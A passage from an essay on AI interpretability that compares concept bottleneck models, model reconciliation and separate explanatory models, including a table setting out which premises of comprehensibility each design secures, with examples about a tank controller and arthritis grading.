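The choice of test cases matters more than the overall rate of agreement. Suppose the tank controller uses a timer to shut the valve, but in the explanatory model it shuts the valve when the tank is nearly full. If the water pressure is normal on 364 mornings of the year and doubles on the other, the model matches the controller 99.7% of the time and is wrong only on the morning the tank overflows.

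Even complete agreement would show only that the explanatory model predicts the controller. If the operator wants to understand the plant itself, Zhu and colleagues require independent evidence about the plant, because the working model could also be wrong about it. They also prefer a working model that people can read directly, if it works well enough. They illustrate their approach with two hypothetical cases and don't test whether it improves understanding.

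### Which premises each design secures

All three designs are meant to make a system comprehensible, but only the concept bottleneck is meant to do so by mapping human concepts directly onto machine representations.

| Premise | Concept bottleneck | Model reconciliation | Separate explanatory model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The operator has one definite model | Open: the designers' list may not be the operator's | Assumed: the system needs an estimate of that model | Sidestepped: the operator learns a written model |
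| 2. Concepts and units match one to one | Secured for names, open for contents | Needs shared terms, but not a complete match | Not attempted |
| 3. The mapping preserves relations | Partly secured: the effects of concepts on the answer are visible if the second step is simple | Secured only as far as one plan requires | Tested only between inputs and outputs |
| 4. The mapping is unique and stable | Secured for names, open for contents | Open: the explanation changes with the plan and the operator | Open: other simple models may fit, and updates can break the match |
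| 5. The mapping is what makes the system comprehensible | Open: simulated corrections do not test operators | Not needed | Not needed |

The bottleneck has an advantage on the fourth premise because its list of names stays the same however often engineers retrain the network, whereas sparse autoencoders can find different features each time. But leakage can change from one run to the next, so the unit called "black wings" may carry extra information about reeds in one network and about the season in another.

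On the third premise, an operator may be able to see how a model relates two concepts, but that relation may still differ from the one the operator has in mind. Koh and colleagues imagine a network that uses swelling to predict severe arthritis because the two usually occur together, although swelling does not cause the disease. A doctor could read the weight on "swelling" correctly and still mistake swelling for a cause.

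Concept bottlenecks are most promising where people have already defined the task by a standard list of concepts, as radiologists do when they grade arthritis from narrowed joints and bone spurs. Such a list is nearly complete, so leakage can add less to the network's accuracy, and trained operators are likely to know the concepts. Most tasks people give language models have no such list.
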